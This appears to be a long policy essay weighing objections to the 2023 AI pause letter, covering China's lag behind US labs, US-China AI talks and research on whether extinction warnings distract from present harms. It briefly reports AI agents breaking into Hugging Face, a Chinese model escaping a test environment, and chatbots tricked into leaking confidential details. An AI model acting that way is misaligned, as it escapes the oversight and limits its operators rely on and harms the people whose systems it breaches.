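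Two releases by the Chinese lab DeepSeek cut the lag sharply. SemiAnalysis compared models on sets of tests chosen for their period, on a scale where 100 means the best result of the time on every test. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. The following month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such models on 12 September 2024. R1 reached their level 130 days later, by the calculation of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

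R1 is good evidence that labs benefit from knowing what works. OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning from users, yet DeepSeek had an equivalent in a little over four months, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. If OpenAI had been on pause in September 2024, DeepSeek might have developed reasoning models later, or it might have developed them first, since its researchers were evidently capable of working out the details. DeepSeek also released R1's weights and described its method, so American labs could learn from it in turn.

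The lag did not keep shrinking after that. By December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

### One model, several lags

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 differ by several months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind the frontier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and about five months behind on a preliminary ECI score. thezvi's median guess was six months.

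The choice of tests explains most of this. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese labs are strong. Developers can also prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open ones lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. If the trends that scaling01 fitted continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

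Many researchers measure the lag of open-weight models instead of Chinese ones. By 2026 the two lags were nearly the same, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. Older open-weight figures make China look closer than it was, because they include American models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which was only 71 days behind in July 2024 by Raschka's measure.

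Two groups have looked at hacking, the ability that worries governments most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier through most of 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated the gap from the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. Mozilla's result is nevertheless close to the four months that Epoch AI gives for open-weight models since January 2026.

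| Measure | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index for comparisons over time (Raschka) | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | 95 days |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware) | Best open-weight models, to 1 September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| ECI (scaling01) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
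| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index for comparisons over time (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The last row is the most recent estimate. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when it was 64 days behind, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. On the same index, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Chinese model is therefore the better choice for American companies that want to run a model themselves, and labs coming out of a pause could study how it works.

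All these figures are measured back from a Chinese model to the American model it has matched. The effect of a pause depends instead on how long China would need to reach the point where America stopped, which is longer for the most advanced American models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its employees had been using it since at least 24 February. In July, scaling01 projected that a Chinese lab would match it on the ECI between 6.6 and 12.5 months after the April date. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out just under seven months after that date and beat Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index. But scaling01 believes Fable 5 to be a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, and Raschka's index rates Chinese models more favourably than the ECI does, so the real interval is probably longer. Counting from February adds another six weeks.

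A national figure for the American lead can also mislead, because at times in 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic held that lead. In July, scaling01 placed Google behind the Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index, though by October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### What six months would have cost

Between May 2024 and December 2026, China's lag fell from about a year to about four months, doubled, and fell again. These changes neither refute nor support Schmidt's objection, because no pause took place, and one might have made the lag fall sooner or further. They do count against the objection's unstated assumption that the United States could keep its lead by not pausing. American labs worked as fast as they could and still lost most of their advantage over China within two years of GPT-4.

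The record of 2023 comes close to a direct test of whether China would have caught up. Chinese labs worked at full speed for the six months after the letter's date and were still about eight months short of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index at the end. To draw level by September 2023, they would have had to do 14 months' work in six, or 2.3 times their actual speed. In the model, this means a *k* of about −1.3, with an American pause speeding up Chinese labs. Some speed-up is conceivable. Nora Belrose, a participant in the debate that Astral Codex Ten reported on, expected some researchers to join labs based in countries that had not paused, perhaps working remotely from home, and those countries' governments to encourage investment in AI. But these changes would have had to more than double China's speed from the first day of a six-month pause, and hiring and investment rarely take effect that fast.

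*k* was probably close to zero for those months. No American lab released a model clearly better than GPT-4 between late March and late September 2023, so a pause would have left Chinese developers with nearly the same models to learn from. The American lead would then have shrunk by however much progress the American labs lost, up to six months. OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and could have continued preparing for it, while Google would have had to put Gemini on hold. If the pause had set the American frontier back by one to four months, which is a guess, the lead would have fallen from about 14 months to between 10 and 13. The United States would have regained some of that later, because delaying American models also delays anyone who wants to copy them.

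The loss probably would no longer have mattered by 2026. Under the formula it is permanent, but the record suggests that followers catch up quickly when they are far behind and more slowly as they get close. A Chinese lab that started 2024 two months closer to the frontier would probably have lost most of that advantage by the time it had nearly caught up.

Astral Codex Ten described a cleverer version of the objection, which accepts that a lead is worth using for safety but holds that the time to use it is just before AI becomes dangerous. If China is two years behind at that point, the West can stop for slightly less than two years. On this view, FLI's pause would have wasted part of the lead in 2023, when the models were weak. But most of the lead had gone by January 2025 anyway, so it could not have been saved for later.

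AI also progressed more slowly in 2023. At that pace, six months of progress added about 3 points on Epoch AI's index. Since the first reasoning models, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so six months now add about 7 points, a little less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now".

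The objection is therefore much stronger against a six-month American pause today. With a lead of three months, the United States would end the pause behind China unless at least half of Chinese progress depended on American progress. If none of it did, the six- or seven-month lead that Barry found in hacking would shrink to a month at most. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown in September 2026 for the same reason as Schmidt, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

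The same arithmetic applies to Amodei. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. Yet a year is longer than any current measure of that lead. To slow down by 12 months from a six-month lead without falling behind, the United States would need a *k* of at least 0.5, and for 24 months at least 0.75. His proposals would raise *L* and slow China down directly. NDTV lists an end to sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling and a ban on unauthorized distillation, all to keep the lead "as large as possible". But if China learned less from American models because distillation was blocked, it would also lose less when American labs slowed down. Lifland believes that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead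 the United States has, and concludes that China would probably have to agree to slow down too.

The objection's claim that Chinese labs could gain ground is *partly borne out*. They closed most of a gap of about a year, but not in the months when FLI wanted the pause, and they have not caught up. The claim that a pause would have helped them gain ground is *untested*. On the estimate for 2023, Schmidt was right that China would have gained something, probably a few months at most, and FLI was right that it would not have caught up.

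## Whether China would have raced on or agreed to limits

The estimate that a pause in 2023 would have shortened the United States' lead by a few months rested on the assumption that Chinese labs would have kept working. Schmidt and Petre took this for granted, but it covers several possibilities. Beijing might never hold back its own companies. It might hold them back for its own reasons but refuse to negotiate with Washington. Or it might negotiate and then reject, or break, any limit on training.

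### Chatbots that had to wait

Beijing held back its companies in 2023 for most of the six months that FLI wanted a pause to last. Baidu presented Ernie on 16 March, but only invited users could try it. In April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI, and the final version took effect on 15 August. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while they waited for the rules, then released several major products. Baidu opened Ernie to everyone on 31 August.

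Aguirre told Axios that September that China's approval process proved governments could slow the release of AI if they wanted to. He was right about release, but the rules did not slow training. They require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and any service that could sway public opinion has to pass a security assessment. Developers must obtain training data lawfully, but the rules do not limit the size of a training run, and they exempt anyone who develops AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Baidu announced a stronger model, Ernie 3.5, in June, when most people in China still could not use its first one.

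China's government kept Baidu's most important product off the market for five months, so it could probably have stopped the company's training runs as well, but it wasn't trying to do that in 2023. The CAC was worried about what Chinese citizens might read in chatbots' answers, and that concern didn't apply to models that nobody outside the company could use.

### From Bletchley to *Qiushi*

Aguirre also thought it "absolutely critical" that China play a leading role at the AI safety summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, and joined 27 other countries and the EU in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration set no limits. On the second day, Britain and a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with the leading companies on testing models before release.

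One Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), later made a promise that covers training. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, it joined OpenAI, Google and others in pledging not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The pledge is voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds.

Chinese officials began to write about losing control of AI. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The third version, from September 2026, warned that AI had already shown a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control, according to a Bloomberg column in The Korea Times, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

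Abroad, China has mostly proposed institutions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that balancing AI development against security urgently required a global consensus (SpaceDaily, *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'*, 2025). That November, President Xi Jinping promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules. The United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies (Dawn, *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). The organization opened in Shanghai in 2026. China risks little by calling for global rules when the leading country is certain to refuse them, so these calls are weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its own labs.

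China's plans and spending suggest that it intends to compete. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 it set up a third investment fund for chips, worth about $47 billion. Its more recent "AI Plus" program, described in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Most of that work depends more on cheap, reliable models than on the strongest ones, so a cap on frontier training would do the program little harm. A cap would do more harm to the plans of China's military and security agencies, which according to Brookings have long wanted AI for both attack and defense.

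Chinese officials warned more sharply about AI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That month Xi said AI should "always remain under human control", and in August a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said it would speed up the legislation itself and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

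In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay published on 16 November in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. The author added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

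An earlier commentary on the journal's website, 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), appeared three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. 钟言 wrote that the answer to the risk was faster governance and certainly not a refusal to develop AI. Some Chinese scientists are more cautious. Yi Zeng, who signed the pause letter, said in an interview carried by China Daily that safety must be the first priority in developing superintelligence.

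| Chinese measure | What it covers | Does it limit the size of training runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Content and public release | No |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance on risks, including loss of control | No |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers' ability to detect, block and reverse bad behavior by agents | No |
| Mandatory standard for agent safety | Still in draft | Unlikely, given its subject |
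| General AI law | Still in preparation | Unknown |

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the second meeting, in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence". Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) valued such working-level contacts but saw no major breakthrough.

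Neither leader came to the meeting to negotiate a slowdown. Beforehand, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led by at least a year, though no current measure supports a lead that large. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his reason for not wanting closer cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

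On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel between them as a direct way for each to alert the other to serious incidents. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to be reported if it hit a Chinese company.

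The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's more specific statement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This seems to extend an understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for human control, but the account does not mention military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would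 work or how anyone would monitor it.

The two countries have announced no limit on training, no shared definition of a dangerous model and no inspections. They have published no results from the dialogue that was due in November. The incident channel is useful even to countries that intend to keep racing, since each wants to know when the other's AI has escaped. The think tank IFP would like the dialogue to also draft joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

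### Chips as a bargaining tool

Advanced chips are what Washington could most obviously offer China in return for limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on chip shipments and had never been money, and a Tencent executive made a similar complaint in 2025. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes both men.

Neither government has publicly tied chip sales to limits on training. The best chip China can legally buy is Nvidia's H200, which is a generation old. According to a Fudan University analysis, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are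 no longer the most advanced. He was describing a commercial schedule and asked for nothing from Chinese labs in return.

Anthropic wants to use the controls to protect the American lead. In May it argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, while looser ones would leave China close to the frontier. A longer lead would give American labs room to slow down. It might also make a deal more attractive to Beijing, because a country that expects to fall further behind loses less by stopping.

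But the controls also make it harder for Beijing to trust an American offer. If Washington proposes a freeze but keeps the chip ban, Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that both have the same purpose. In *Qiushi*, 青原 blamed unilateral export controls for a loss of trust that was holding up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, Washington will have less to offer. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

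Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centers abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, yet Xi broke with decades of practice to meet Trump at the airport and pledged more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". The summit is only a small test, but the chip restrictions did not keep Beijing from talking and may have encouraged it, though accepting a limit on training would be a much larger concession.

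### Why the side that is behind might sign

A country that is behind will view a freeze very differently from a ceiling. A freeze stops every lab at its current level, which keeps the country behind, while a ceiling only bars labs from going above a fixed level, so the country can keep advancing until it reaches the level where the leader had to stop.

FLI proposed a ceiling at the level of GPT-4. Chinese labs took about a year to pass GPT-4, so China could probably have accepted a six-month ceiling in March 2023 without stopping a single training run. Its main concession would have been letting inspectors in, which Beijing might well have refused. Schmidt's objection would have applied even if China had signed and kept its word, because the ceiling would have held back US labs while allowing Chinese labs to gain ground.

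A ceiling would restrict China more today. Suppose both countries agreed not to go beyond the current American frontier for a year, and Chinese labs were four months behind and kept advancing at their usual speed. They would catch up with the American labs after four months, then have to stop for the remaining eight. Because the United States would lose its lead, it would have more reason than China to refuse.

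China's nuclear history shows why a country that is behind may distrust a freeze. In 1963, when it had no bomb, China denounced the test ban signed by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as a fraud meant to protect their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It signed a comprehensive test ban in September 1996, two months after its last test. But countries sometimes accept limits that keep them behind. In 1922 Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have, partly because it could not have kept up with American shipyards. In 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

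By the same reasoning, Beijing has more reason to accept a freeze when it is losing ground than when it is about to catch up. From 2023 to 2025 China closed most of the gap, so those years were a poor time to propose a freeze.

A follower may also refuse limits because it has not yet seen the danger. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried American developers. In remarks quoted by The Korea Times, he said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. By that reasoning, a warning from American labs could prompt Chinese labs to go faster. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, and a recent DeepSeek paper co-written by Liang calls the behavior of AI agents "untrustworthy", so Chinese labs may not have to go much further to feel the risks.

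### Who should move first

In January 2026 Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop building powerful AI. He argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped, those countries would "simply keep going", because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. By September he had made coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", the third step of his plan, after embedded evaluators and coordination among democracies. The steps did not have to come strictly in that order. In November he praised the incident channel but still wanted the United States to maintain its export controls.

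His change of mind about China was modest. He went from seeing no way to get an agreement on slowing down to thinking one was worth attempting, but enforcement worried him in both January and September. His plan would ask China to slow down while denying it the chips it most wants, so Beijing's main reason to agree would be a shared fear of losing control of AI. That may be enough if the fear expressed in *Qiushi* is sincere and widely held in the leadership, but outsiders can't be sure that it is.

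Others would seek China's agreement first. Lifland thinks a long enough slowdown would probably need it, and MIRI's draft treaty starts from a coalition led by the United States and China. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive calls the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". China's record supports the view that it will talk, but includes no example of it slowing its frontier training for anyone.

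Opponents of a slowdown can point to that gap. Feith (2026), a former national security official, told a Senate committee in June that America must win the race, and that vast quantities of advanced American technology had probably reached China through smuggling and loopholes. If Washington struggles to track its own chips, it has little reason to trust a Chinese promise about what those chips are computing. American labs would also be much more exposed than Chinese ones to lawsuits, leaks and a hostile press if they cheated.

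In September, however, Chinese state media attacked the American executives' proposals, CNA reported. One would expect Beijing to welcome talk of slowing if it helped China. *China Daily* called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and *Global Times* called them a "Cold War playbook". A Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering". But the proposals combined pacing with tighter chip controls, so these reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would have received an American pause alone in 2023, which would probably have delighted it.

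The assumption that Beijing would not restrain its own companies is *partly borne out*. Beijing delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 and now regulates their agents, but it has announced no limit on how large a model they may train. The assumption that it would not negotiate is *not borne out*, though the talks have produced only modest results. Whether Chinese labs would have kept training through an American pause is *untested*, but they did so while their own government held up their products, and there is little reason to think a halt in California would have stopped them. It is also *untested* whether China would accept and keep to a verified limit that also bound the United States, because no American government has publicly offered one.

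## Whether warnings of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms

The pause letter supported its warnings by citing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its authors responded on the DAIR Institute's website on 31 March 2023 that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" of AI. They listed three: companies exploit workers and take other people's data, synthetic media spread prejudice and pollute the supply of information, and a few firms gain power at everyone else's expense. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output. They also objected to FLI's phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that it shifts responsibility from the builders to the software.

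Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into three years later.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from the present problems of AI. In AI Snake Oil, they set one such problem beside each of FLI's fears. For the fear of machine-made propaganda flooding the public, they pointed to the news site CNET, which had found errors in 41 of 77 articles it had drafted with an automated tool. For the fear that all jobs would end, they pointed to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. For the fear of losing control of civilization, they noted that users had already tricked almost every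 chatbot into revealing confidential details about itself. The same weakness could expose people's personal data once companies built assistants on such models.

Emily Bender, a linguist and another co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", also called the letter hype, writing online that its questions about nonhuman minds helped the people building AI to sell it. Kapoor and Narayanan called this "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticizes.

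The objection contains three claims: that people would care less about present harms, that lawmakers and funders would neglect them, and that hype would help the companies. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the public might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while its government focused on the risk of AI escaping human control. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, made the second claim when she said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

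The Future of Life Institute replied that the two sets of problems are "not mutually exclusive". It said it had already supported the EU's AI Act, American action against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons. It answered the charge of hype by saying that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at many tasks. It said it might be wrong about where this was leading, but that the stakes justified caution.

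### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

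Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single subject, which was AI's threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

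Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated only AI's *capability* to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how *likely* each outcome was within ten years and how large its *impact* would be. The third experiment included all three questions and was partly meant to replicate the first two.

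If the extinction headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table gives the change in points. The P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P-value corrects for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | P | Adjusted P |
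|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
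| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction. Most of the effects on concern about immediate risks were also positive, which suggests that a story about one danger of AI makes readers slightly more wary of the others. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

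The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the exception, and the critics would have predicted it. People may find a biased algorithm less serious after reading about the end of humanity. But the effect narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05 after adjustment, and it did not recur in the third experiment. The third result's P-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with that result. The third experiment was also larger, and its participants each rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Even a simple average of the two results gives a fall of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

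Hoes does not seem to have been hoping for a result in FLI's favor, since she announced it online with a dig at "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result but objected to that remark.

The experiments still have important limits. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, while the public saw a year of front-page coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through that year, so even people who read nothing in the experiment had probably heard that AI might kill everyone. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, so the questionnaire didn't capture the competition for attention that concerned the critics. In ordinary life, a reader who spends ten minutes on an article about extinction has ten fewer minutes for one about wrongful arrests.

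No outside team is known to have repeated the experiments, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied a related question. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have never produced a lasting public movement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaign groups and wanted to know what would mobilize the public. Their result suggests that extinction stories distract so little because most people don't dwell on them.

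### What the newspapers covered

A front page has limited room, so editors have to choose what to cover. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described some negative effect of AI. Of these, 50.6 per cent covered harms to society such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risks. Environmental damage, which the critics also care about, was the least covered category, at 1.86 per cent.

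The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the articles, and in a check against human readers it put about 15 per cent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The gap between 7 and 50 per cent is too big for such errors to explain. But an average over nearly three years could hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when coverage of extinction crowded out everything else.

Coverage of present harms could also have grown even if its share of the total fell. Suppose that no article mentioned existential risk before the letter, and that 7.24 per cent discussed only that risk afterwards. Coverage of other harms would still have grown if total coverage of AI's harms rose by more than about 8 per cent. Several of the studies that Allaham and colleagues review found a sharp increase in news about AI, so present harms almost certainly got more coverage after 2022 than before.

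Sweden provides a small before-and-after comparison. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read every opinion piece about AI that they could find in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of the 74 pieces, 31 discussed short-term risks, 11 discussed long-term risks and 32 discussed neither. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but short-term warnings increased faster, so the data show little sign that warnings of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. None of the pieces on long-term risk came from a politician or NGO. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written a piece in February 2023 whose title means roughly "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", so the team had other readers classify her articles.

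Google search trends also suggest that the warnings did not draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites trends in which interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. Uuk works for FLI, so the paper is not neutral, but anyone can check the trends.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) gives the critics some support. It found that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and that unexplained references to "AI risks" became more common. A reader told only that AI is dangerous doesn't learn who is being harmed or which company to complain to.

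The claim that people would care less about present harms is *not borne out*. People heard a great deal about extinction after March 2023 and still rated immediate harms as more likely. It is *untested* whether they would have cared even more without the warnings, but the experiments give little reason to think so.

### What legislators did about present harms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

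Legislators do not appear to have neglected present harms. Laws on those harms came earlier than the handful of state laws on catastrophic risk and are far broader in scope.

| Law | Harm | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans in force since February 2025 | Surveillance and manipulation | Bans social scoring, building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools |
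| Colorado AI Act, signed May 2024 | Discrimination | Makes companies guard against bias when AI helps decide on jobs, loans or housing |
| Take It Down Act, signed May 2025 | Fake sexual images | Makes publishing them without consent a federal crime; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Illinois therapy law, August 2025 | Bad mental health care | Bars companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional |
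| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Requires a plan for users who talk of suicide and regular reminders to children that they are talking to a machine |

The Take It Down Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2. Congress has passed nothing comparable on catastrophic risk. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm, in the same month of 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and also set a reporting rule for the largest models.

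Lawmakers also heard from the critics. On 18 October 2023 Bender testified to two House subcommittees, and her statement, *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, opens with a greeting to Jay Obernolte, who chaired one of them. Her testimony did not persuade him to set catastrophic risk aside. In 2026 he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is entirely about such risk.

DAIR got part of what it asked for. European law now makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data, and a California law on training data took effect in January 2026, but model designs remain secret. No measure in the table protects the people who label data or filter toxic text, who came first on DAIR's list.

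Parents of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots sued the companies and testified to the Senate. Their lawsuits and testimony are a clearer cause of chatbot laws than anything FLI or its critics wrote. Officials then moved quickly. Pennsylvania's government set up a task force that had about ten cases under review in 2026, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers* (2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed barring children from chatbots unless their parents agreed. An identifiable victim probably sways legislators more than abstract argument does. FLI had noticed the problem early, and its March 2023 reply to critics mentioned a man who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot.

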